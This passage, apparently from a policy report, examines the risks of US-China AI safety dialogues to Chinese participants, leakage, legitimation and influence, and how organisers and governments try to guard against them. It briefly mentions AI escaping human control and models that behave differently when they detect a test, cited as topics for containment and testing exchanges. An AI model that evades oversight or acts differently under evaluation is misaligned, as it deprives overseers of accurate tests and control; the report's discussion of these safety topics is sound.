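Gao Shanwen's case is closer to a policy dialogue. Gao was chief economist at SDIC Securities, a state-owned company, and often advised the government. At a Washington forum co-hosted by the Peterson Institute for International Economics in December 2024, he said that China's economy might have been growing at less than half the official rate of about 5 per cent. "We do not know the true number of China's real growth figure," he said (quoted in Wits University, 2026). *Xi Muzzles Economist In Drive To Silence Criticism* (Wei, 2025) cites unnamed people who said that Xi was furious, ordered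 an investigation and then told officials to discipline Gao.

Wei's sources may be right that Gao was disciplined but unreliable on Xi's mood, which few people could have seen. By their account, Gao got into trouble for what he said in Washington, not for going there. He contradicted an official statistic on which the leadership's reputation depends. An AI scientist who warns that machines could escape human control does not contradict the leadership this way, because the Party journal *Qiushi* has printed the same warning. A scientist who told a foreign audience that a Chinese regulator's safety tests did not work might face a risk closer to Gao's.

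Chinese security officers have also detained foreign visitors. In June 2026 they arrested Min Zin, an analyst of Myanmar's politics, in Kunming. He is not a Chinese citizen, so his case is evidence about the risk to visitors rather than to their Chinese hosts.

### Pressure on people who attend American events

Prosecution is rare, but American officials say milder pressure is common. In June 2024 the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, said Chinese officials had pressed citizens to stay away from 61 public embassy events since November 2023. He said they had also tried to intimidate some who attended, including by interrogating them at home late at night. One venue cancelled an embassy concert, citing a power cut, but held other events on the evenings before and after. China's foreign ministry called his remarks "factually inaccurate", according to The Jakarta Post's *China denies claims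 by US ambassador that Beijing hinders relations* (2024).

Han's *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges* reports a similar complaint from unnamed State Department officials, who said that Beijing was harassing Chinese citizens in US-led exchange programmes. One official said that Chinese academics had cancelled their places after the MSS publicly used academic exchanges as an example of foreign espionage. The official also said that fewer people were willing to work with American partners because of a 2017 law that puts foreign nonprofits under close scrutiny.

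These officials had a motive to blame Beijing for slow progress on the exchanges that the two presidents had just agreed to expand. But Burns spoke under his own name and gave a number that the Chinese government could have disputed in detail. The claim about the MSS is also easy to believe, because the ministry publishes its warnings. The pressure is likely to be strongest on events run by the American government. A workshop that a state-backed Beijing laboratory hosts with a foreign nonprofit already has a Chinese institution's approval, so its guests probably have less reason to fear a visit from security officers.

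### Travel controls on AI staff

China has increased its controls on people in the AI industry since early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the reasons given were officials' fears that the travellers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips.

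At about the same time, DeepSeek's staff reportedly began handing in their passports. The company had just become famous for R1, a model that rivalled American ones at a seemingly much lower cost. The Next Web dates the passport story to March "earlier this year", which would mean 2026, but it belongs to the spring of 2025, after R1 came out that January.

In late May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the controls had spread to other private companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relays that start-up founders, researchers and executives in "advanced AI work", including staff at Alibaba as well as DeepSeek, now need approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. According to The Next Web, employers collect the passports, and it is hard to tell company policy from government guidance. Both articles retell the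 Bloomberg report, so they do not confirm each other. Neither establishes how senior someone must be to need approval, how often officials refuse it, or whether they accept a safety conference as a reason to travel.

The reports are still fairly credible. They fit a long-standing practice at universities and state companies, and the exit ban on the founders of Manus. However, that case was about Meta's purchase of the company, and the wider controls seem meant to keep secrets and skilled people in China, so a researcher whose employer holds their passport is not necessarily under suspicion.

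The travel controls affect safety dialogues unevenly. They are most likely to keep company researchers, who know most about the newest models, at home. Professors already needed official approval (*shenpi*) to travel. Organisers can avoid the problem by meeting in China, as IDAIS did in 2025, but this gives the hosts more chances to use the guests for publicity. Organisers can also hold meetings online. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the Senate panel by video, although nothing indicates that anyone had stopped them from travelling.

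### Whether anyone has suffered for AI safety work

None of these reports names a Chinese scientist whom the authorities punished for taking part in an AI safety dialogue. Dong and Yuan worked on politics, Gao on the economy, and the travel controls apply to people because of what they know. Taking part in such dialogues may also help a scientist's career. A week after the Senate panel, Tsinghua advertised Xue's part in it on an institute website, which suggests that the university was not worried about the contact.

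This is some comfort, but the number of people involved is small. If 60 Chinese scientists had joined such dialogues and each ran a 2 per cent risk of a punishment serious enough to become public, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that none of them had yet suffered one. A 2 per cent risk of prison would be a lot to ask of someone invited to a dialogue. Milder penalties, such as a missed promotion or a quiet talk with the university's Party secretary, would rarely become public.

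The leadership has also favoured the subject for as long as these dialogues have existed. Dong's meetings were acceptable for two decades before they were used as evidence against him. If relations with Washington collapsed, investigators could look back at years of emails and dinners that broke no rule enforced at the time.

### What the surveys measured

A survey could reveal the milder pressures that court records miss, but nobody appears to have asked Chinese AI scientists about them. The nearest evidence from inside China is fairly reassuring. For *Changing Perspectives Towards Conditions for Sustainable EU-China Academic Collaboration*, Cai, Qiao and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on Chinese higher education in July and August 2024, inviting more than 180 and receiving 72 valid responses. Most respondents saw government policy as supportive of work with European partners, and 74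 per cent said that university policy effectively encouraged collaboration in many or all fields.

When Cai and colleagues asked about the main challenge to collaboration, 44 per cent of respondents chose scientific nationalism. Respondents who thought Europe had caused the change in relations complained that European universities treated Chinese researchers as possible spies, that visas had become harder to get and that partners were reluctant to be seen with them. On these answers, the foreign side was at least as big an obstacle as the Chinese government.

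The survey has serious limits as evidence on this danger, and Cai and colleagues say it does not represent Chinese academia. They found respondents through their own professional networks, which favour people who already work with foreigners and have come to no harm. Some invitations went out on WeChat, which Chinese authorities can monitor, so even anonymous respondents might have answered cautiously. Only 22 per cent of respondents worked in the natural sciences. The questions were about policy, and someone may truthfully call a policy supportive while knowing a colleague whose passport was taken away.

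Two larger surveys asked directly about repression, but their respondents worked outside mainland China. In 2018 the political scientists Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex emailed 1,967 social scientists who studied China and worked in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Hong Kong. They received 562 complete responses. Over the previous ten years, about 9 per cent of respondents had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for questioning by the authorities, and about 5 per cent had struggled to get a visa. Long detention and physical harm were very rare.

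Twelve per cent of the foreign scholars surveyed said someone had contacted a Chinese friend or colleague about their work, as did 17 per cent of those who did intensive fieldwork. Officials were more likely to approach the Chinese contact than the foreign scholar. The 12 per cent figure could overstate the risk to any one Chinese colleague, because each scholar may know dozens of people in China and needed to report only one, but some colleagues would never have mentioned a visit from the police, so it could also be too low. The survey cannot establish what happened to the people who were contacted.

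Many respondents were more worried than their own experience seemed to justify. Two thirds considered their research sensitive, though 57 per cent had experienced no repression. Vague rules have this effect because people who don't know where the limit is stay well away from it.

*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 362 China scholars in Japan in March 2025. Of these, 27.1 per cent reported obstacles to their research, 21.8 per cent had met censorship, and 43.2 per cent took political sensitivity into account when advising graduate students. Scholars of literature, thought and philosophy reported comparatively little disruption, which supports Zhang's view that the danger depends heavily on the subject. Military AI is surely one of the more dangerous subjects for a workshop, while making language models reliable may be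 closer to philosophy in risk.

### Pressure from the American side

Chinese scientists can also get into trouble with US authorities. In January 2024 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that American officers had refused entry to dozens of Chinese people with valid visas over the previous few months (Fortune, 2024). Many were students returning from a holiday or a family visit. Xie described an eight-hour interrogation on arrival. His count is as hard to verify as Burns's, and he had a similar motive for giving it. Refusals continued in 2026, when officers at Seattle turned back Chinese scholars, among others.

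Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States have reason to be cautious too. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 such scientists at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the figures are too high to dismiss for that reason. Researchers who know both countries' languages and laboratories are well placed to act as go-betweens in a safety dialogue, but many have learned to avoid contact with China.

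American scholars without family ties to China also hesitate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, an American scholar describes inviting five young colleagues to join an expenses-paid delegation to a health forum run by a joint US-China academic venture. Two never answered, and three were keen at first but withdrew within days. The scholar blames a fear of stigma among Americans, along with the long journey and China's espionage law. Some universities now forbid staff to accept Chinese money for travel because they fear losing federal grants.

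Penalties are more severe in China than in the United States. An American researcher may lose a grant or a security clearance, and a Chinese visitor to the United States may lose a visa and be questioned for a day at the airport. The China Initiative put some academics on trial, but they were tried in open court with lawyers of their choice, which is partly why so many of the cases failed. Dong's family, by contrast, never received a copy of the judgment against him.

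### Who is left to speak

Foreign participants have a reason to care about the danger to their Chinese colleagues beyond sympathy. If only approved people can attend, foreigners will hear mainly approved views and may mistake them for the views of Chinese experts in general, even if everyone speaks honestly.

Even modest filters can have a large combined effect because they multiply. In a hypothetical example, Chinese experts are evenly divided over a government policy. If supporters are twice as likely as critics to apply to a dialogue, and officials are twice as likely to approve a supporter who applies, four supporters will attend for every critic. A foreigner there would conclude that 80 per cent of Chinese experts back the policy, when only half do.

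A third filter operates in the meeting itself. Where a university requires a second colleague to be present and a written record afterwards, a participant who doubts the official position has good reason to repeat it anyway. According to *Clouded Vision*, Chinese sources have become increasingly reluctant to speak to foreigners one on one, the setting in which people are usually frankest. Chen Wenling, a Chinese think-tank scholar whom Zhang cites, has called for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" for what academics say abroad, which suggests that mistakes are currently risky for them.

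Policy scholars also have an official task. A 2015 government document describes think tanks as instruments of public diplomacy that should strengthen China's voice in the world. Wang Wen of Renmin University admits, in Zhang's summary, that it is difficult to speak convincingly to foreigners while keeping to the official line. A scholar who fails at this may face criticism at home from colleagues, officials or angry social-media users.

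This links the danger to Chinese participants with the worry about influence, although it does not meet the strict test for influence, which requires a concealed instruction or payment. A foreign visitor can come home with a distorted picture of Chinese opinion even if every Chinese speaker was sincere and no united-front body was involved. The China Reform Forum used officers posing as reformers to mislead its guests, but a permit system could mislead guests in the opposite direction, without any pretence, by keeping the real reformers at home.

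Disagreement about technical risk seems to get through the filter fairly well, since Zeng's position on superintelligence at the Senate panel went beyond Chinese policy. The panel provides little evidence about more sensitive subjects such as censorship. Nobody asked the Chinese guests about them, so their silence is weak evidence of fear.

How much the filter matters also depends on what the foreigners want to learn. Approved speakers are good sources on what Beijing might accept in an agreement, and the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were useful because their government trusted them. They are much poorer sources on whether Chinese companies follow the safety rules or officials doubt a policy. On these questions, ten approved speakers who agree provide little more evidence than one, because the same process selected them all.

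## Proposed safeguards and how they have worked

Dialogue organisers cannot change which Chinese experts get permission to travel, but they decide who pays, where to meet, whom to invite and what to publish. The fullest advice on these choices is a report that Guest and colleagues wrote for IAPS in October 2023, the month IDAIS first met. They studied earlier meetings that resembled AI safety dialogues: Pugwash; the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA; and a series of workshops on AI ethics for Eastern and Western researchers. They also drew on two handbooks by experienced organisers of Track 2 talks and, for the rest, on their own knowledge of AI governance.

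The handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country. Nearly everyone at Asilomar came from the United States or a friendly country, and the authors admit that they had little experience of safety dialogues. The practices they recommend are therefore based on reasoning and have not been tested, and the authors tell organisers to depart from them where the reasons don't apply.

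### The IAPS practices and warning

Guest and colleagues want funding from a foundation with no strong party ties and no reputation for being hard or soft on China. They cite Cyrus Eaton's support for Pugwash as a cautionary example. They suggest meeting in a country that has fairly good relations with both China and the United States, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Inviting participants from other countries can make the event look less like a contest between the two powers. But of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides China and the United States that is not a clear American ally, so adding countries can easily make the event look like the United States and its allies facing China.

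The report favours participants who keep to agreed rules, can look beyond official positions and know the people the dialogue is meant to influence. It recommends inviting some who are wary of the other country and some who are friendly towards it. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. To limit the spread of AI capabilities, organisers can forbid discussion of technical specifics and perhaps leave out researchers who work on the most advanced models.

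Some of this advice conflicts. Guest and colleagues also encourage technical discussion, because scientists from rival countries find it easier to cooperate on questions that have a right answer. They encourage shared meals and excursions too, which build trust but are also where a tired engineer is most likely to reveal too much. Sticking to published research works fairly well against leaks in technical discussions but does little to prevent them in these social settings.

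They also warn that a dialogue could discredit the people who attend. Some observers may see them as disloyal for meeting an adversary, and officials may think they are conducting a private foreign policy. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids Americans to negotiate without authority with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, though no one has ever been convicted under it. Discrediting the participants would weaken the people who care most about safety. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

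Guest and colleagues think organisers can often answer such criticism by explaining why rivals need to discuss shared dangers. This is probably too hopeful, since Sanders gave much the same explanation before his panel and it did not satisfy his critics. Less prominent people may find their careers harmed less publicly. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance. The charity has also heard that even visiting might rule someone out of certain Western government jobs. This last claim is hearsay, but it may well deter young researchers who believe it from going.

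### Safeguards for each danger

The IAPS report covers leakage and damage to participants' reputations, but its list of harms omits legitimation and united-front influence. The best source on those two risks is the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* (2019), which draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts, nearly all China specialists, at 11 American think tanks.

Visitors can limit legitimation by controlling what they sign and what others publish in their name. They can check the Chinese text of a joint statement as well as the English, name a specific danger instead of praising "AI safety", and publish their own full account quickly. Some of the Hoover interviewees speak to Chinese media only on live television or in writing. One refused to write an article for Xinhua but gave it a background interview in which she expressed negative views. Xinhua then drafted a positive article under her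 name. She managed to stop its publication, and her institute now refuses nearly all interviews with the Chinese press.

Controlling what is said does not help if a host profits from the visit itself. A Chinese think-tank director told one of the American analysts that a university's Party secretary had paid him a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars for bringing a prestigious group of Western China specialists. The story is second-hand and the sum is surprisingly large. If it is true, the visitors gave the university what it wanted by turning up, and only choosing a different host would have prevented this.

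The Hoover Institution recommends that think tanks guard against influence by disclosing who funds each event and agreeing on a common code of conduct for dealing with Chinese institutions. Knowing the donor's name isn't always enough, because the terms of the gift matter too. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, founded by the former Hong Kong leader C. H. Tung, did not interfere with two books it funded. In another case, it wanted half the contributors to be Chinese and asked to review the manuscript before publication, and the American scholar involved looked for money elsewhere.

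Briefings may be more useful for AI scientists than for the specialists Hoover interviewed. Those specialists mostly trusted themselves to resist pressure but worried about colleagues who did not know China. One described having to talk retired American officers "off the ledge" during a dialogue with their Chinese counterparts, because the Americans wrongly thought they were being tough. A machine-learning professor on a first trip to Beijing is in a similar position to those officers. A briefing can explain who employs the hosts and what their stock phrases mean. After the trip, the visitors can compare the questions they were asked. Some Chinese scholars came to American think tanks with barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions, especially before summits, and such a pattern is easier to see when several people pool their notes.

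Another simple safeguard is to let each side choose its own delegation, although officials would still screen the Chinese members. Several analysts said that Fu Ying preferred American partners sympathetic to Beijing's view and kept out people who would challenge it. One think tank was strongly advised to exclude a well-known China specialist if it wanted to meet Fu.

To prevent leakage, organisers can agree on topics beforehand, and employers can review slides and papers before anyone travels. These measures work for prepared material but not for answers to questions. Chairs can stop a discussion that drifts towards unpublished results if they know enough to notice. Travellers can leave their usual laptops at home.

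Chinese participants mainly need predictability. Organisers should ask before naming, quoting or photographing them, and should not bring in reporters unannounced. Because guests apply for permission to attend a particular event, organisers need to send the agenda early and keep to it. An improvised visit to a ministry could take a guest outside what their university approved. Respecting the approval process makes guests safer, but it also means that foreigners hear only from the narrower group of people who are approved.

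### Whether to name the participants

The sharpest conflict is over whether to name participants. Keeping names secret protects Chinese participants from attention that could hurt them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who has been talking to Western experts and on whose behalf.

Secrecy gives Chinese participants only limited protection. Guest and colleagues think that organisers neither could nor should hide attendance from governments. A Chinese scholar told one of Hoover's interviewees that every meeting with an American expert leads to a written report, so the Chinese authorities will often know what someone said despite the Chatham House rule. Secrecy does help protect participants from a hostile public, such as the nationalists who wanted Chinese Nieman Fellows investigated. It also gives officials who quietly approved a trip less reason to change their minds.

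Openness also has limits, since it did not expose the China Reform Forum's officers at the time. Publishing names is more useful in the long run, because Joske would have had much less to follow if the meetings had been secret.

Full disclosure suits people whose contacts are already well known. It lets signatories gain credibility from their work on safety, as the IDAIS scientists do. Paul Berg, who organised the Asilomar conference, thought that inviting journalists had kept it from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. But publicity can also reduce openness. In May 2018 Senator Marco Rubio asked in a letter why a Washington think tank had not publicised a Chinese speaker's position in an association tied to the United Front Work Department. The think tank had planned to mention it at the event, but the speaker withdrew after an article appeared about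 the letter. He later spoke at another think tank, which did not mention the affiliation, and nobody in Congress complained.

When a dialogue discloses nothing, participants can speak and change their minds without an audience, which is valuable in the first years. But the public has to trust the organisers, because it cannot tell a careful dialogue from a captured one.

Guest and colleagues tentatively suggest a compromise, in which organisers name the people who would benefit from publicity and state that others also attended. But a partial list can make the missing people look suspicious. If ten of twelve Chinese attendees appear on it, anyone with a photograph of the dinner can identify the other two.

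A better compromise is probably to have separate disclosure rules for institutions and individuals. Organisers could always publish the funders, hosts, partner organisations and agenda, name Western participants by default, and name Chinese participants only with their consent. The influence critics fear comes through sponsors and hosts, so outsiders would have most of the information they need to check for it. This approach fails to protect a guest whose institute is so small that naming it identifies them. A university that wants publicity may also press its staff to consent, so organisers should ask each guest in private and leave the name out unless the answer is clearly yes. Releasing the names years later would not remove the risk to guests, because old contacts can still be used as evidence, as Dong's were.

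### The 2024 science agreement

Governments have their own safeguards. The United States and China first signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December for five years. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reported that it now covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of these technologies includes AI. A State Department official said the agreement was limited to cooperation between governments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

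CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* reports that earlier versions of the agreement also encouraged work between universities and laboratories, which the current one does not. Washington thought the old agreement governed only its own projects, whereas Beijing read it as support for scientific contact in general. A Chinese professor seeking permission to work with Americans may therefore no longer be able to cite the agreement in support of the request.

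The new text contains the protection that Chinese participants in AI dialogues most need. Under it, neither government should arbitrarily detain, harass or intimidate an individual, or impose an exit ban, in connection with cooperation under the agreement. American negotiators wanted this for American scholars doing fieldwork in China, but it applies regardless of nationality. However, it covers only activities under the agreement, so it does not protect participants in private talks on AI. CSIS suggests that universities could publicly adopt the agreement's principles for their own projects. That might improve how they handle data and credit, but it could not stop the Chinese police from detaining or harassing participants.

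An annex sets up an optional way for the two governments to exchange data on equal terms. Some Americans opposed the agreement altogether, and the Washington Times (2024) noted that the Biden administration renewed it despite complaints about stolen technology and hacking linked to the Chinese state. Limiting the agreement to basic science addresses part of these complaints but leaves AI researchers without any agreed protection.

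### Export controls, registration and research security

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Published information is generally exempt, as are results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, so the legal limits are roughly those a cautious organiser would set. For example, an American may discuss a published paper with someone from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but may need a licence to share a company's unpublished methods, because the Academy is on a restricted list.

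The government can change what the export-control rules allow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a 2026 order under those rules that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. Under such an order, even letting a Chinese guest type a question during a safety demonstration could break the law. Organisers need current legal advice for any session that involves a model.

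Registration laws address the risk of influence. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people to register if they do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal. It exempts genuine academic and scientific work, but not political activity on a foreign principal's behalf. A scientist who returns from Shanghai and tells Congress what he now thinks does not have to register, but he might have to if a Chinese body asked him to speak to Congress. Australia has had a similar scheme since 2018 and Britain since July 2025. Britain's scheme includes a stricter tier, which initially covered Russia and Iran but not China.

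These laws fit the strict definition of influence well because they apply to hidden instructions rather than a person's opinions. Their weakness is that they rely on self-reporting. An unwitting guest of a front organization has nothing to register, and someone knowingly hiding an arrangement with the MSS will not register, though a prosecutor can then charge that person without proving espionage.

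British and Australian research-security guidance mostly relies on universities' judgement. In 2019 Britain's security agencies launched the Trusted Research guidance, asking academics to find out who a partner is, who funds it and how its government might use the work. Since 2021 a government team has advised universities on particular cases. Australia's guidelines, written jointly by officials and universities and revised in 2021, cover similar questions and add training and cybersecurity. Both countries also have compulsory rules. Australian public universities must tell the foreign minister about certain agreements with foreign institutions, and the minister can cancel them. 80,000 Hours notes that since 2020 Britain has required security vetting for students from China and some other countries seeking to take postgraduate courses in AI.

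Most of this guidance is meant for joint projects rather than conversations. An organiser can still use its questions about partners, which take an afternoon to answer. Answering them would identify an institute with open military ties, but probably not a front organisation whose staff had false career histories.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS have used many of these practices in their Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Participants described the dialogue at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Brookings staff proposed it to Fu Ying at a forum in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. By January 2025 the two institutions had held eleven rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online.

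The Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest paid for the talks. Brookings discloses this and stresses its own independence. Forrest is outside American party politics, which fits the IAPS report's advice, but his company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore to China, so he has a commercial interest in calm relations. Nothing in the public record suggests that this interest affected the talks.

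The two teams published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, said that privacy reduced the pressure and that dinners and side conversations were "incredibly powerful". The teams exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If each military believes that the other is unaware of these failures, both have a reason to rush weapons into service, and the memos removed that reason.

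Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed scenarios in which an AI accident leads to a crisis. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country was China and which was the United States, and when the delegations met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The delegations took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each feared most. That was useful, but such choices might also accidentally disclose what a country's systems can do, a risk that invented scenarios reduce but do not remove.

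The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on it, said that discussing a term such as "meaningful human control" was partly a way to find out why the two sides understood it differently. The glossary is a modest but useful achievement, given how much confusion the word *anquan* has caused.

The organisers also cite a larger success, that the participants agreed on human control of nuclear weapons before Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been under secretary of defence for policy and could plausibly have taken the idea to the White House. But the United States had already publicly adopted the principle in 2022, so the open question is why China agreed. Nobody on the panel said how the experts' view had reached Xi or whether it had mattered to him. The dialogue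 may well have helped, but the published record shows only that the presidents' agreement came after it.

The Chinese participants claimed less for the talks. Xiao Qian of CISS said the teams had met their original aim of building understanding, but that tension between the governments had made progress difficult and limited. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable Chinese statements. After five years, the talks had not produced the openness about military plans that would most reassure American critics.

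The public event also gives a little evidence about candour. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly disagreed. Chinese participants could evidently disagree in public about technology, but nobody asked them to disagree with their government.

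In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded after seven years of talks, R. David Edelman said that "mutual interest", not trust, had kept the talks going. He also praised Track 2 because governments have "total deniability" about its results. Deniability protects governments, which can pick up a good idea and ignore a bad one, but it doesn't protect the participants. A government that can deny any connection with a dialogue can also disown its citizens who took part, and a Chinese scholar has far more to fear from that than an American does.

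### Proposals for the official talks

Official talks avoid some of these problems because the participants have authority to speak and to disclose information, but the talks can still fail through poor preparation. In the same podcast, Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the 2024 meeting in Geneva "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He wants diplomats to settle the agenda beforehand.

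Asia Society also blames the choice of delegates. General diplomats and White House staff led the talks on the American side, without the technical bodies that test advanced models. Both countries have what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". The American centre that knows most about testing, part of the Commerce Department, works with companies by voluntary agreement and cannot stop them from releasing a model. China has no agency with a clear mandate to judge the risks of advanced models. Asia Society therefore proposes technical exchanges between expert bodies, with political oversight above them.

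This arrangement could also guard against leaks, because a technical specialist would know which official had to approve a disclosure. However, if CnAISDA became the Chinese expert body, regular meetings would legitimize it by giving it the foreign recognition it seems to have been founded to gain.

In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a small survey in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven former officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues and six people from Track 2 talks or AI safety work rated twelve topics for value and chance of progress. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the officials thought progress more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, misuse of AI to make chemical, biological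 or nuclear weapons ranked near the top.

Thirteen people from one diplomat's network cannot represent either profession, but the gap between the groups is a useful warning that people who design dialogues may be more optimistic than those who have had to negotiate. Kimmel suggests starting with one or two narrow working groups and asking companies, scientists and others for public comments beforehand, as Washington did for its new trade board with China. Public comment would bring in outside expertise without giving private participants any role in the negotiation.

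China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October panel at which Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing". The governments would begin by sharing limited facts about incidents, including ones already public. Matt Sheehan preferred technical exchanges on subjects such as how to confine a model securely, or how to test one that behaves differently when it detects a test. These could improve safety more than Chan's proposal, but they also come closer to the technical detail that RAND advised Americans to avoid. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now and preferred standards and guidelines.

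None of these proposals guarantees that either government will answer when the other calls. In 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary called on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. EconoTimes found in November 2026 that public statements about the AI incident channel did not explain what would happen after an alert. Regular test messages would be an easy safeguard, since each government would at least learn whether the other replied on an ordinary day.

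### Evidence that the safeguards work

Most of the support for these safeguards comes from argument or from the people who use them. Guest and colleagues did not test their practices. Brookings used its safeguards in a real dialogue, but the participants judged the dialogue themselves, and there was no similar dialogue without the safeguards to compare it with. The Hoover Institution found that Chinese efforts did not appear to have changed the American debate significantly by 2018. Its interviewees all said that they refused to give in to pressure, but analysts who had been influenced would say the same, and some interviewees admitted softening their tone.

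Research-security rules have come closer to being evaluated, because Stoff and colleagues counted joint papers. The count measures whether scientists changed their partners, but not whether the rules prevented harm.

The most direct evidence is a single anecdote, though one with a clear action and result. When China seemed likely to refuse a visa to one member of an American think tank delegation, the think tank threatened to cancel the whole trip, and China granted the visa.

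Better tests would not be difficult to run. Organisers could give a meeting's notes to engineers who did not attend and ask what they could infer about unreleased models. Researchers could check whether Chinese outlets quote visitors more accurately when an independent transcript is available. Organisers could also ask Chinese participants in private, a year later, whether attending had caused them trouble, though a written record of the answers would create a new danger.

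### Refusing to meet

Refusing to meet is the strictest safeguard, because it prevents visitors from leaking secrets at a meeting or lending the host prestige by attending. Some of the Hoover interviewees wanted to reduce or end contact until Chinese institutions became as open as American ones. The report itself recommends cancelling a trip whenever China denies a visa to any member of the delegation, because otherwise Beijing decides who represents the other side.

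Kimmel favours talks with Beijing but accepts much of the broader case against them. The argument is that Beijing has little reason to concede anything, can use long negotiations to delay measures it dislikes, and appears responsible by taking part. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, but the promise depended on a hacker's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge, and it did not last. Kimmel still favours talks because some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, threaten both countries whatever they think of each other. That is a good reason for narrow official talks, but a weaker one for large public conferences, where hosts gain prestige and nobody can commit a government.

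American think tanks have some leverage when they threaten to stay away, because Chinese institutions value them as respectable partners. Critics worry about the prestige these visits give the hosts, but that prestige is also the source of the leverage. Think tanks that refuse all engagement lose it because they have nothing left to withhold.

The harm from broadly refusing to engage is clearest in science. CSIS reports that joint American and Chinese publications have fallen since 2018, while China's work with the European Union has continued to grow. Americans have not replaced the lost partnerships with others, and several studies suggest that investigations of scientists, especially those of Chinese origin, reduced American scientific output. These findings concern laboratory research in all fields, so they cannot be used to estimate the loss from cancelling an AI dialogue.

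The main loss from refusing dialogues would be personal contacts that people can use in a crisis. Meserole said that relationships formed in person had helped the Brookings talks survive the move online during the pandemic. Refusal would also not stop distillation, hacking or theft, and Chinese newspapers could still quote foreigners from the Western press.

A Western boycott would spare Chinese participants new meetings that an investigator might later hold against them. But it would not remove the risk from past meetings, and it would deprive safety advocates of foreign colleagues who may strengthen their case at home. Chinese participants can already decline invitations they consider too risky. A boycott would make that decision for all of them, including those who have weighed the danger and still want to come.

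Institutions can refuse some kinds of engagement and accept others. A university can turn down a laboratory that works with the Xinjiang police's suppliers and still send a professor to help define what counts as an AI incident. A company can keep its engineers away from a workshop on testing methods but let its policy staff discuss when to notify a government. This approach takes more work than a ban, because someone has to examine each partner and agenda, but it loses far fewer of the benefits of engagement.
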